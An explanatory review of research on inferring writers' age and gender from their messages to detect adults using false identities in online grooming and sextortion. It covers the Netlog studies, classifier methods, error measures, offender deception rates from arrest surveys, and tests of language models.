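# Inferring age and gender from text to detect online grooming and false identities

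## What author profiling is and what it is asked to detect

Author profiling means estimating a writer's traits, such as age group or gender, from how they write. In the early 2010s, researchers at the University of Antwerp began adapting it to child protection. They wanted software that could detect adults posing as children, and men posing as women or girls, in chat rooms and on social networks.

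*Detecting Deceptive Behaviour in the Wild* (Peersman, 2018), a doctoral thesis that drew on Belgian court files, quotes two chat messages from a child sex offender who claimed to be a sixteen-year-old girl. One tells a girl how beautiful she is and adds that the writer would like to be her. The other asks whether she wants to share a secret. No moderator would have questioned these messages if a sixteen-year-old girl had really sent them, because they are suspicious only when the reader knows that an adult wrote them.

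Moderators usually don't know whether a profile is accurate, and they can't read everything. In *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks*, Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh proposed that software compare each profile with its owner's writing and flag mismatches for a person to review.

Child-protection researchers and police want author-profiling tools because they shorten the search for offenders. Platforms hold the messages and would have to run the screening. Privacy advocates object to analysing everybody's messages to find a few people. Critics of automated gender inference doubt that software can infer gender from text without relying on stereotypes.

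### Profiling, attribution and the content of a chat

People make choices as they write, such as which of two synonyms to use, whether to use a full stop, and how to shorten "why" when they are in a hurry. Stylometry measures such features of style. In *Explanation in Computational Stylometry*, Daelemans describes style as a set of consistent choices that belong either to one author or to a group, such as teenage authors; profiling relies on the group's choices.

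Authorship attribution uses an individual's writing habits to identify who wrote a text. The textbook example is the *Federalist Papers*, a set of eighteenth-century political essays, some of disputed authorship. Peersman recounts that researchers settled the dispute by counting function words, small grammatical words such as "of" and "the", and comparing the counts with those in other texts by the three candidates. A related task, authorship verification, is to decide whether one person wrote two given texts. A detective could use it to test a suspicion that one man runs two accounts.

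Both tasks need writing samples from a particular person. A platform that screens its users has no suspect and no sample, so profiling is appealing because a profiler can assess a stranger. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), which describes a shared task for text-analysis software, makes the same distinction between the style of individual authors and the style of classes of authors.

Detecting grooming from what people say is another separate task. Grooming means preparing a child for sexual abuse by winning trust, compliance and secrecy. In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a review of research up to December 2025, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe it as a process with stages, from forming a relationship through emotional manipulation and the testing of boundaries to escalation. A content-based detector looks for the language of those stages. Daelemans gives the examples of directive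 language and checks that no one else is around. Real chats between offenders and children rarely reach researchers, so many studies use chats with decoys, who are adult volunteers or police officers posing as children to attract offenders. An and colleagues warn that such chats may not capture how offenders and real victims talk.

The two methods fail in different ways. Content-based detectors have trouble with the early, friendly stages of grooming. They also produce false alarms because, as Peersman notes, an offender's seduction resembles ordinary flirting between adults or between teenagers. A profiler might detect the compliment from the fake sixteen-year-old, but when a forty-year-old man grooms a child without lying about his age, there is no false claim to find. The value of false-profile checks for child protection therefore depends heavily on how often offenders lie.

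### Three uses of the estimate

The most direct use is to compare an inferred age with the stated one to detect age deception, which means presenting oneself online as belonging to another age group. Here that is mostly an adult posing as a child. Earlier profiling studies had sorted writers into decades (teens, twenties, thirties), but child protection needs a single boundary, which can be taken from the law. In *Text-Based Age and Gender Prediction for Online Safety Monitoring*, van de Loo, De Pauw and Daelemans (2016) used sixteen, the age of sexual consent in Belgium, and noted that an operator can move the boundary to suit another purpose. Platforms also practise age inference, a broader task in which writing style is at most one input. It estimates a user's age from behaviour, account data or text, without a document or a face scan.

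Comparing the gender inferred from a person's writing with the one they state is meant to detect gender deception, which is presenting a false gender in order to mislead someone. Being transgender is not gender deception, and neither is playing a character in a game. The argument for checking gender rests on crime statistics. Peersman and colleagues pointed out that the vast majority of offenders are male, though they also cited a study in which women were the abusers in 6% of juvenile cases. They described how an offender may pose as an adolescent of the victim's own sex to win trust, or as an attractive adolescent of the opposite sex to seduce the victim. With any given victim, only one of these disguises requires a man to fake his gender, and a man who poses as a boy passes the gender check. Van de Loo and colleagues treat a gender mismatch as an extra cue, weighed together with age and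 content.

An operator can also feed either estimate into a grooming detector. In the design by van de Loo and colleagues, a second classifier checks a conversation for sexual content and grooming when the estimate contradicts the user's profile, for example when the profile is of a fourteen-year-old girl but the text suggests an adult man. The case goes to a moderator only if this check is also positive. This spares moderators many false alarms, but an offender with an honest profile never reaches the content check, however explicit his messages are.

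Estimating the ages of both people in a conversation, whatever their profiles say, makes it possible to detect sexual talk between an apparent adult and an apparent child even if neither person has lied about their age. Van de Loo and colleagues wanted one classifier to find writers under sixteen, the potential victims, and another to find those sixteen and over, the potential offenders.

### What a mismatch can and cannot show

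A mismatch is a clue that a profile may be false, but it doesn't prove deceit or a crime. Going from a mismatch to the conclusion that a crime occurred requires three separate inferences.

An estimate of age or gender may be wrong because the person doesn't write like others in the same group. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* reports on an online game in which thousands of players guessed the age and gender of Twitter users from their tweets alone. More than 10% of the users did not write in the way the players associated with their biological sex, and players often took older users for younger ones. The paper concludes that age and gender in language are social variables, tied to how people present themselves, rather than fixed biological facts. If that is right, some mismatches don't come from faults in the software, and more data of the same kind won't remove them.

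Register causes similar errors. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers on happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The seventeen-year-old had written in a formal, hedged style, as a student might for a teacher. Claude Fable 5 matched that answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 assigned it to an adult in 38 of 42. When Lee withheld the list of candidates and asked the models to estimate the writer's age, no model came close to seventeen in more than a third of trials. Lee chose the texts because they contradict stereotypes about how people of different ages write, so the figures are not an error rate for teenagers in general, but they show that a model can mistake a child who writes carefully for an adult.

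The subject matter can also make the estimate less accurate. In *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) tried to profile writers of abusive language, and their age estimates had an error margin of ten years, enough to mistake a fourteen-year-old for an adult. They urged caution about using such estimates to assess threats.

A false profile does not necessarily indicate a deceitful purpose. A twelve-year-old may add some years to get past a minimum age, and a woman may choose a man's name to avoid harassment. Even an adult who deliberately poses as a teenager has not groomed anyone by that act alone, so evidence of grooming has to come from the conversation.

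### From messages to a flag

Most systems in this literature follow the same sequence, which starts with labelled messages, meaning texts whose writers' age and gender the researchers know or think they know. Peersman and colleagues in Antwerp obtained about 1.5 million posts from Netlog, a Belgian social network popular with teenagers, together with the age, gender and location on each user's profile. They could not verify the profiles by hand, so they assumed that few were false and treated the false ones as noise. Relying on unverified profiles is a slight weakness when training a detector of false ones, but the assumption is workable as long as few ordinary users lie on their profiles.

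Next, a program turns each message into features, things it can count. Some are whole words, including function words, which writers choose less consciously than their topic. Others are character n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive characters. The word "niiice" contains the four-character sequences "niii", "iiic" and "iice". Daelemans explains why character n-grams work well in stylometry. They occur more often than whole words, so their frequencies are easier to estimate. They also capture punctuation and word endings, and a spelling mistake changes only a few of them. Van de Loo and colleagues add that writers are often less aware of their habits at this level, which should make those habits harder to fake.

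A learning algorithm then finds which features go with which group. It might treat each message as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and look for the boundary that best separates adults from children. Researchers test the resulting classifier on messages left out of the training set. Careful researchers also put all of a user's messages in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier cannot score well merely by recognising people it was trained on.

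For a new message, many classifiers produce a probability, say 0.7 that the writer is an adult. One short message is thin evidence, so the system has to combine several. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities for *n* messages from one account, a simple rule takes their average,

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and flags the account when the average exceeds a threshold. Another rule counts the share of messages that look adult. Peersman tried both, as well as a second classifier trained to do the combining, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Take an invented account with fifteen messages, four of which score 0.9 and eleven 0.2. The average is 0.39, so a threshold of one half leaves the account alone. A rule that flags any account with at least a fifth of its messages on the adult side would catch it, since four in fifteen is 27%. An adult who imitates a teenager well, but not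 all the time, would leave just this pattern.

Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. A lower threshold catches more adults but also wrongly flags more children. Van de Loo and colleagues prefer to err towards flagging because a human moderator inspects each case before anyone acts. That is reasonable if a false alarm only takes up the moderator's time, but less so when it also means that a stranger has read a child's private conversation.

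Large language models shorten this sequence because an operator no longer needs a labelled collection to get an estimate. *SPARC* (2026) traces the move from classifiers built on counted features to general-purpose models that infer personal traits directly from text, an ability that recent research treats as a privacy risk. But a confidence threshold is useful only if higher confidence means an estimate is more likely to be right. Lee found that in five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated or negatively related to accuracy, so raising the threshold from 70% to 90% would not have filtered out the errors.

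### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a platform screens 1,000 accounts whose owners all say they are under sixteen. Adults run 100 of the accounts and children run the other 900.

| Who runs the account | Flagged as adult | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An adult | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A child | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table. The 120 children the system wrongly flagged are false positives. The 20 adults it missed are false negatives.

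Recall is the share of the people sought whom the system flags: 80 of 100 adults, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged: 80 of 200, or 40%. The same system can thus catch four adults in five and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, puts them into one number:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53.

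The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot earn a high F-score by flagging everybody.

Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the system classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. It is 86% in the table, but a system that flagged nobody would reach 90%. Each group also has its own F-score. For the children in the table it is about 0.92, and the average over both groups, called the macro F-score, is about 0.73. A study that reports only the average can make the detection of adults look considerably better than it is.

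The base rate is the share of the screened population made up of the people being sought, in this case adults. The table uses 10% because it is easy to read, not because it is realistic. If adults ran a smaller share of the accounts, precision would fall even if the classifier's error rates for adults and children stayed the same.

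## How often offenders lie about their age or gender

The best-known figures on how many online offenders use a false identity come from University of New Hampshire researchers, who questioned US police about arrests made from July 2000 to June 2001, in 2006 and in 2009. In all three periods, most offenders who met their victims online did not pretend to be children. But the figures cover only people the police caught, and even the 2009 figures are older than most of the apps teenagers now use.

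### Arrests in the United States

For the first survey, described in *Internet-initiated sex crimes against minors*, Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2004) sampled more than 2,500 law enforcement agencies and then telephoned investigators about individual cases. In 129 cases, the offender and the victim had met online. The victims were mostly girls aged 13 to 15. Most offenders did not hide that they were adults, and 76% were older than 25.

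A later review of the same data, *Online “Predators” and Their Victims* (Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2008), reported that 5% of offenders pretended to be teenagers when they met their victims. That is about six people in a sample of 129. The margin of error runs from about 2% to 10%, by a rough calculation that ignores the survey's weighting.

The review suggests why so few offenders lied about their age or gender. Most of these men wanted to meet a teenager for sex, and a man of thirty who has posed as a fifteen-year-old can't keep up the lie in person. They usually raised the subject of sex online, and most victims who went to a meeting expected it. Of the victims who had sex with the offender in person, 73% did so more than once. Offenders who did deceive victims often promised love and romance when their intentions were mainly sexual, and estimating age or gender can't detect that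 kind of lie.

By 2006 the share of offenders who posed as minors may have been much higher. In *Online Predators*, Wolak, Evans and colleagues (2013) charted the results of the first two surveys, and a category labelled "Deceit - minor" rose from 5% of arrests to 20%. The 5% matches the earlier figure for offenders who posed as teenagers, so the label presumably means the same thing. Yet they wrote that the nature of these crimes had changed little, which is an odd description of a fourfold increase, although four in five offenders still did not pose as minors.

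Offenders were also meeting victims in different places by then. In the first survey, 80% of cases began in chat rooms and none on social networking sites. In 2006 the shares were 40% and 33%. Social networking sites prompt every user to fill in a profile, which might encourage people to invent one, but the survey can't show whether that caused the increase.

A neighbouring category in the chart, "Deceit - sex", fell from 21% to 15%. It appears to mean hiding a sexual motive, not lying about gender. The chart has no category for gender deception.

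The third survey used a broader measure of deception. *Are crimes by online predators different from crimes by sex offenders* compares 143 offenders arrested in 2009 who had met their victims online with 139 who already knew their victims in person and also sent them sexual messages. Deception was more common among those who had met their victims online, but it occurred in only a minority of cases. Some of the offenders who knew their victims in person also used it. A coach can't convince a girl he trains that he is fifteen unless he uses another name, so an offender in his position must either hide his identity or lie about something else. The 2009 finding therefore can't extend the series from 5% to 20%.

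### Taking a few years off

A more ordinary lie than posing as a child is to take a few years off one's age. In one case in the 2013 article, a 24-year-old man met a 14-year-old girl on a social networking site and told her he was 19. Their conversation became romantic and sexual, she believed she was in love, and they met several times for sex.

An offender can lie about his age without posing as a minor. A study that counts any false age would include him, but one that counts only claims to be under eighteen would not. The two studies could therefore report very different rates of lying about age from the same police files.

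Software would almost certainly miss his lie. A classifier with its boundary at sixteen or eighteen puts both 19 and 24 on the adult side, so his writing would match the age on his profile. A system that estimated his age in years would have to detect a five-year gap, but the age estimates described earlier for writers of abusive language had a ten-year error margin. The lie may still have mattered to the girl, who could have seen 19 as close enough to her own age for a relationship.

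### Three types of offender in Europe

The European Online Grooming Project's *Online Offending Behaviour* (2012) summarises in-depth interviews with 33 men convicted of online grooming in the United Kingdom, Belgium and Norway, together with chat logs from Italy. Thirty-three interviews can show how offenders differ, but not how common each kind of offender is.

The project sorted the men into three types: intimacy-seeking, adaptable and hyper-sexual. Kingston University (2011) used an earlier label, "distorted attachment", for the first type. Intimacy-seeking offenders regarded the contact as a relationship and generally used their own identities, as did most of the men in the US arrest studies. Adaptable offenders adjusted their approach to the child, and some changed their identity to do so. Hyper-sexual offenders wanted sexual contact quickly, often had little interest in the child as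 a person, and were the most likely to use a false identity.

They also left less text to examine. Julia Davidson, one of the project's researchers, told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that conversations in police chat logs turned sexual within two minutes. If a child didn't respond, the offender moved on to another. In interviews, offenders said they had no need to groom a child when they could ask for sex or a meeting straight away.

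This is a problem for author profiling, which needs text. Among US offenders who went on to meet their victims, Wolak, Evans and colleagues found that 64% had communicated with them online for more than a month beforehand. A month of messages gives a classifier plenty of text, but most of these men had not lied about being adults. An offender who lies and leaves after a few lines may give it almost none. The two findings come from different countries and different kinds of sample, so they don't prove that liars write less. But a classifier tested on long chats may not do as well against offenders who use false identities.

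### Posing as a girl to extort money

Offenders in financial sextortion usually use a false identity. The offender, who may have no sexual interest in the victim, typically poses as a girl or young woman on social media, flirts with a teenage boy, and persuades him to send a sexual image. The offender then threatens to send the image to the boy's friends and family unless he pays.

None of the pressures towards honesty in the arrest studies apply here, because the offender doesn't intend to meet the boy, may live in another country, and needs the deception to last only until he gets the image. A heterosexual boy is also unlikely to send an image to someone he believes is an adult man, so the offender has a reason to fake his gender even if he doesn't fake his age.

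In December 2022 the FBI warned that offenders often used fake female accounts to target boys aged 14 to 17. Over the previous year, US law enforcement had received more than 7,000 reports of online sextortion of minors, with at least 3,000 victims, most of them boys. The warning did not give the share of cases in which the offender claimed to be female, or the ages offenders claimed.

Which check could work depends on the claimed age. If a man of 25 poses as a girl of 16, both his age and gender are false, and either check might find a mismatch. If he poses as a woman of 22, only a gender check could. The offender may also be a teenager blackmailing another boy, in which case an age check could correctly classify him as young and so fail to flag him.

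### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different crimes. The US surveys of 2000 and 2006 mostly describe men who wanted to meet teenagers, and about three-quarters of the cases in both years involved a face-to-face meeting. Sextortion for money takes place entirely online, so the 5% figure may be useless as a guide to it today even if it was accurate in 2000 for men who wanted to meet teenagers.

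The estimate also leaves out offenders who were never arrested. Wolak and colleagues noted in 2008 that many sex crimes against minors, perhaps most, never reach the police, and that teenagers who had sex with an adult without force often don't see themselves as victims. The missing cases could bias the estimate in either direction. In half of the cases in the US surveys, investigators described the victim as in love with the offender or as feeling close friendship for him. A girl who knows her boyfriend's age and wants to protect him has little reason to report him, and leaving out such cases makes deception look more common than it is. But a child who exchanged pictures with a supposed classmate may never learn that the classmate was an adult, and leaving out those cases makes deception look rarer.

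Unlike arrest data, surveys that ask adults about their own behaviour can include people the police never found. *Effects of Using Identity Deception and Suggesting Secrecy* (Bergen, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) surveyed adults who reported sexual interactions with strangers online during the past year and grouped them by the age of the person they had contacted. However, such a survey relies on people admitting deceit when they may also be admitting to a crime, and "identity deception" covers more than a false age.

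*Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders* (Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor, 2005) reports that investigations in which officers posed as minors produced a quarter of all US arrests for internet sex crimes against minors in the year from July 2000. Between the first two surveys, arrests of people who had solicited only undercover investigators rose by 381%, to about 3,100, while arrests for crimes against young people the offender had met online rose by 21%, to 615.

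The 5% figure avoids this problem because it comes from crimes against real children. A share calculated from all the 2006 arrests for online solicitation would mostly reflect how people behaved towards police officers. The people these officers caught were somewhat older and more middle class than those who solicited real teenagers, and fewer had a history of violence. But the two groups overlapped, as one in eight of those the officers caught had also committed crimes against real adolescents, which the police discovered through the operation.

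Decoy chats may also miss the offenders most likely to lie. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that adult volunteers posing as children can't agree to webcam sessions or send pictures. Offenders who want quick gratification therefore switch to someone else, and few of their conversations end up in decoy collections. If these are largely the hyper-sexual offenders of the European typology, the collections under-represent false identities.

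### The most that identity checks could catch

Suppose that a share *d* of offenders claim an age on the wrong side of a system's boundary, and that the system catches a share *r* of those. It then catches

*d* × *r*

of all offenders. With the 80% recall of the invented platform in the previous section, the US figure for 2000 gives 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 offenders in 100. The figure for 2006 gives 16. Perfect software would raise these numbers only to 5 and 20.

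Sextortion could raise the limit a great deal. If half of a platform's offenders were extortionists, nine in ten of whom posed as girls, and the other half behaved like the men in the US surveys, between 48% and 55% of all its offenders would be using a false identity. The mix and the nine in ten are invented, but the example shows that the value of these checks depends heavily on which crime a platform faces. Sextortion also makes the gender check more important relative to the age check. A platform that expects mainly extortion would gain little from software that separates adults from children if the offenders pose as 20-year-old women.

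Some of the accounts that an age check flags correctly will belong to the police, because an officer posing as a thirteen-year-old girl is an adult with a child's profile, which is what the software looks for. Mitchell, Wolak and colleagues, in *Investigators using the Internet to apprehend sex offenders*, examined 544 US undercover cases that ended in arrest in 2006, and in 76% of them officers had posed online as minors. A platform that suspended every such account would interfere with investigations, and to exempt the officers it would need to know who they were.

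A platform may not need author profiling to detect the honest majority of offenders. If a man gives his age as 35 and the girl he is writing to gives hers as 14, their profiles already show that an adult is contacting a child. Estimating her age from her messages becomes useful when she has overstated it. Lykousas and Patsakis note that minors do this to register.

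## Predicting age and gender from ordinary users' messages

Researchers usually test author profiling on people who had no reason to lie about their age or gender, which is easier than profiling people who are trying to fool the software. The most useful tests for child protection use posts from the Belgian social network Netlog, because so many of its users were young. In the version of the collection that Peersman describes, 131,753 people wrote about 1.47 million posts, and children aged 11 to 15 wrote about 887,000 of them.

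The posts were public and short, averaging about 12 tokens (words, emoticons and punctuation marks). As van de Loo and colleagues note, Netlog could not supply private messages, although offenders are more likely to groom children there than on public pages.

### How writing changed with age on Netlog

Flemish users wrote much as they spoke and typed fast, so their posts were full of dialect and abbreviations. "W8" stood for "wacht" (wait), and "kbda nimr" for "ik heb dat niet meer" (I don't have it any more). Dialect has no standard spelling, and Peersman lists eleven ways in which users wrote "schoon" (beautiful). Ordinary language software worked poorly on such text. Peersman and colleagues found that a program for labelling parts of speech treated "dak" as the noun "roof" when the writer meant "dat ik" (that I).

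Peersman sorted the non-standard words in 7,952 posts into chat slang and regional speech to find out who used them. Each post came from a different user, with equal numbers for each age from 11 to 49. Among users from Brabant, the region around Antwerp and Brussels, the estimated chance that a word was chat slang rose from about 15% at age 11 to 19% at 15, then fell to 5% at 28. The chance that a word was regional also peaked at 15, at 11%, and was close to zero by 49.

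So a classifier has a real difference to detect, but a short message contains little of it. A twelve-word message from a 15-year-old would include about two slang words on average, compared with fewer than one for a 28-year-old. Gender had no significant effect on either kind of word.

Slang use also rose slightly between the ages of 29 and 33. Peersman hypothesizes that these users belonged to the first generation in Flanders to learn to chat online as teenagers. If so, some of the apparent differences between age groups come from generation rather than age. The posts that van de Loo and colleagues used date from the winter of 2010–11, so a fifteen-year-old who wrote one is now about thirty. A classifier that still treated that teenager's writing habits as signs of childhood would misjudge the age of any adult who had kept them.

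### One message through a classifier

The program would process the invented message "nowt 2 do lollllll :-)", which has a northern English dialect word in place of the Flemish ones, in two steps. It first shortens any run of identical letters to three, so "lollllll" and "lolllll" both become "lolll". It then cuts the text into 16 overlapping character 4-grams, starting with "nowt", "owt_" and "wt_2" and ending with "l_:-" and "_:-)", where each underscore stands for a space.

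Peersman added a second set of features that describe spelling. The program checks each word against a spell-checker and a list compiled by hand, and records whether it is standard and whether it is a function word. In the example, "nowt", "2" and "lolll" are non-standard and "do" is standard. The program also records stretched letters, repeated punctuation, unusual capitals and emoticons. It has no label for dialect, so it can distinguish "nowt" from "lol" only by their character sequences.

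With these spelling features alone, the classifier labelled every message as a child's. When Peersman combined them with character 4-grams, the F-score for adults rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. This small gain took a lot of manual work, and it suggests that the 4-grams already captured most of the slang.

Naive Bayes, the method that did best on single messages, treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. It starts from the odds that any message comes from an adult, then multiplies them by one ratio for each feature:

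odds(adult | message) = odds(adult) × *P*(*f*₁ | adult)/*P*(*f*₁ | child) × *P*(*f*₂ | adult)/*P*(*f*₂ | child) × …

Here *P*(*f*₁ | adult) is how often the first feature appears in adults' messages. Suppose adults write one message for every five by children, so the starting odds are 0.2. Suppose too that "nowt" is half as common among adults as among children, "olll" a quarter as common, and the emoticon with a nose four times as common. The odds become 0.2 × ½ × ¼ × 4 = 0.1, or a probability of about 9% that an adult wrote the message.

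The method is called "naive" because it assumes that features occur independently within each age group, which they don't. The stretched "lolll" produces three overlapping sequences, "loll", "olll" and "lll_". If each is a quarter as common among adults, the method counts the same habit three times, which lowers the probability that the writer is an adult from 9% to 0.6%. The method may still put the message in the right group, but its probabilities are much less reliable than they appear.

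A support vector machine avoids some of this. In its linear form, it gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and classifies the text by whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Training sets all the weights together to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, so features that always occur together can share the weight. A text's distance from the boundary is a rough measure of confidence. Van de Loo and colleagues used this method with 15,000 features, a third of them words and word pairs and the rest sequences of three or four characters.

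### From one message to fifteen

Peersman's single-message test compared children aged 11 to 15 with adults aged 20 or over, who wrote about 17% of the messages. The best version classified each message as written by a child, an adult man or an adult woman, then merged the two adult groups. Its F-score for adults was 73.7%. It identified 81% of the adults' messages, but children wrote about a third of the messages it labelled as adult.

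A version with only two groups had reached 83% precision but found just 56% of the adults' messages, so the higher F-score came from accepting more false alarms.

The results were much better with fifteen messages from each person. Peersman used 13,604 people and tried two ways of combining their messages. Pooling all fifteen into one text gave an adult F-score of 88.8%. Classifying each message separately, then training a second classifier to combine the results, gave 89.8%. Even this better method missed about one adult in nine, although these people were presumably not hiding their age. The gap between the two methods was much wider when adults posed as children.

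Fifteen messages of this length contain fewer than 200 words, an amount an active user can easily write. The single-message result is more relevant for offenders who leave after a few lines.

The gain from extra text also has a limit. Van de Loo and colleagues gave their classifier everything each person had posted and compared its performance on texts of different lengths. For texts of 5 to 10 tokens, the average F-score over both age groups was between 68% and 77%, depending on the age boundary. For texts of more than 1,000 tokens, it was above 90% at every boundary except 16, where it was about 87%. Even with more text, a boundary at 16 is hard to draw because fifteen-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds write alike.

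### The missing years around eighteen

Peersman's figures of 73.7% and about 89% exclude everyone aged 16 to 19, because whether a relationship between an eighteen-year-old and a fifteen-year-old is illegal can be hard to determine without a police investigation. But these users made up nearly a quarter of the people in the collection, and a working system would have to assign each of them to the younger or older group.

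The first Netlog study shows how much the age gap helps prediction. Peersman and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 10,000 single posts from each age group and tested it against three sets of older users. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Under-16s compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Users aged 16 and over | 71.3% |
| Users aged 18 and over | 80.8% |
| Users aged 25 and over | 88.2% |

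Van de Loo and colleagues split Netlog users into a younger and an older group without leaving out any ages. Their accuracy was 76.7% with the boundary at 16 and 91.7% with it at 28. Part of that rise occurred because a higher boundary puts most users in the younger group, so guessing "younger" is usually right. But the scores also rose with the boundary when the two groups were balanced. The errors clustered around the boundary wherever it was set.

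This is less damaging than one would expect from the 76.7%, because the worst mistakes were not the most common. Of the people the classifier placed under 16, 76% were under 16 and 91% were under 18. It recognised 75% of users aged 16 and over as 16 or over, as well as 87% of those aged 18 and over and at least 90% of those past their mid-twenties. Most offenders in the US arrest survey for 2000–01 were older than 25, the range where the method works best, but a nineteen-year-old offender would fall outside that range.

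An operator can also change the classifier's threshold. In one trial by van de Loo and colleagues, doing so let the classifier identify 92% of users aged 18 and over, but it also labelled more under-16s as older. They chose the threshold using the same data on which they reported the result, and they warn that it may not generalize to new data.

In Peersman's fifteen-message set, 78% of the children were girls and 66% of the adults were men, so part of a classifier's score could come from detecting gender instead of age. It is somewhat reassuring that when Peersman and colleagues balanced gender as well as age in the earlier study, accuracy in separating under-16s from those aged 25 and over rose slightly, to 88.8%. In a related test with equal numbers of posts by boys, girls, men and women, the classifier put about 10% of boys' posts and 12% of girls' posts in an adult group, so boys' writing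 was not inherently harder to recognise as a child's. It is less certain that this holds for a classifier trained on nearly four girls for every boy.

### Gender is harder than age

In the four-group test, the classifier confused men with women more often than adults with children. It labelled about 20% of men's posts as women's and 12% as a boy's or girl's.

On single messages, Peersman's best F-score for male users was 46.6%. The classifier found fewer than half of the messages by males, and more than half of the messages it labelled male came from females. Using all of a person's posts, van de Loo and colleagues reached an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 59% for always answering "female". Their classifier identified only 53% of the male users and labelled 20% of the women and girls as male.

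Because of financial sextortion, a gender check would be most useful for detecting false female profiles, and these figures are poor for that purpose. On this evidence, the check would miss nearly half of the men behind such profiles, even if they did not try to write like women, and would wrongly flag one in five real women and girls. Better accuracy would not settle the separate dispute over whether software should assign people a gender at all.

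Adding a measure of positive and negative feeling raised van de Loo and colleagues' gender accuracy slightly, to 69.8%, but did not improve age prediction. Some blog and Twitter studies from before 2015 reported much higher scores for gender, up to 88% or 89%. Peersman points out that these studies had far more text, and that in one Twitter study accuracy fell from 75.5% to 66.5% when the researchers used one tweet per person instead of several.

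### New sites, new topics and angry writing

All the Netlog scores come from models trained and tested on data from that site. In the first study, the most helpful words included "grts" (greetings) and "fotokes", a Flemish diminutive for pictures. These words would not help on an English-language site, and they could go out of fashion.

In *Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets*, Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on English blogs, tweets and other social media posts from the PAN shared tasks. To see how well it worked on other sites, they applied it to users of the book site Goodreads and the pornography site Pornhub. It chose among four adult age groups, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The figures below are for the version that classified each message and then combined the results.

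| Where the test users came from | Age group correct | Gender correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| The PAN collections | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Pornhub | 29.2% | 49.7% |
| Goodreads | 25.3% | 72.3% |

The classifier had become useless for predicting age. Peersman and colleagues attributed this to the new topics and perhaps to the years between the collections. The scores on the PAN data are imprecise, because the reported averages imply a test group of only about sixty people, which would give the 76.7% a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. That margin is far too small to explain the drop. The study included no children, so it can't show how well a classifier trained to tell children from adults would have done on the new data. There is no obvious reason to expect a classifier that relies on teenage slang to transfer between sites any better.

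Peersman and colleagues considered gender prediction more robust because it beat random guessing on both sites. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, since about 76% of the Pornhub users said they were male and 67% of the Goodreads users said they were female. Labelling every Pornhub user male would have done much better than the classifier, including a version that pooled each person's messages and reached 65%. On Goodreads, the classifier beat labelling everyone female by about five points.

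They then ran the models on 35 darknet forums, where users discussed markets for drugs and other illegal goods. The age model placed 59% of the users between 18 and 24, in line with earlier beliefs about cybercriminals, and the gender model found more women than surveys had suggested. But nobody knew the users' real ages or genders. Given the results on Goodreads and Pornhub, the agreement on age is weak evidence that the model was right, and the finding about women may just be an error. The study was not about child sex offenders, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

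Angry writing also differs from ordinary chat. Van der Vegt and colleagues asked 789 British adults to write two texts of about 120 words each, one about their current thoughts and one abusing a politician they disliked. The best model identified the writer's gender from the abusive text 70% of the time, which was little better than always answering "male", since 64% of the writers were men. Age estimates were off by an average of ten years. The writers' ages had a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of nearly 13, so guessing 37 for everybody would have done about as well, if the ages followed a roughly normal curve.

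Predictions from the calm texts were no better than those from the abusive ones, at 64% for gender and with an error of nine years for age. The weak results are therefore more likely due to the short texts and the small number of writers, only about 630 of whom were available for training, than to abuse hiding a writer's traits. Nobody in the study was under 18 or trying to win anyone's trust, so it bears only indirectly on grooming.

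A platform can fix some of these failures by retraining the classifier on its own recent messages. On Netlog this took little data. When Peersman and colleagues cut the training set from 10,000 posts per group to 1,000, accuracy in distinguishing under-16s from users aged 18 and over fell only from 80.8% to 77.4%. Correct ages are harder to get. If a platform's young users routinely overstate their age to get an account, a classifier retrained on their profiles will learn to label children's writing as adult.

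### Language models that need no training examples

A large language model needs no labelled messages and can use both the content and the style of a text. For instance, a complaint about a chemistry test suggests that the writer is a pupil, even if every word is spelled correctly.

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev, drew attention to this ability. According to *SPARC*, they used 520 real Reddit profiles, which people had labelled with eight personal attributes, and showed that language models could infer such attributes without having memorised the text. They did not release the profiles because the information was sensitive. Later researchers have relied on substitutes such as SynthPAI, a set of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Tests on invented people protect privacy better, but the models that wrote the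 comments may have exaggerated the cues that other models use.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, predicted age and gender without training for the task and did worse than classifiers trained for it. Its mean F-score for age group was 0.12, compared with 0.35 for the trained classifiers and 0.24 for random guessing. For gender it scored 0.49, the same as random guessing, while the trained classifiers scored 0.69. A model can score below chance when it puts nearly everybody into the same one or two groups.

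Some newer models are much better, at least on Lee's small matching test with the three exam answers. GPT-4o, from 2024, made 25% of the matches correctly, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company two years later, made 63%, and Claude Fable 5 made 94%. But Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4, also recent, still did no better than chance, so an operator can't assume that a new model can infer age well.

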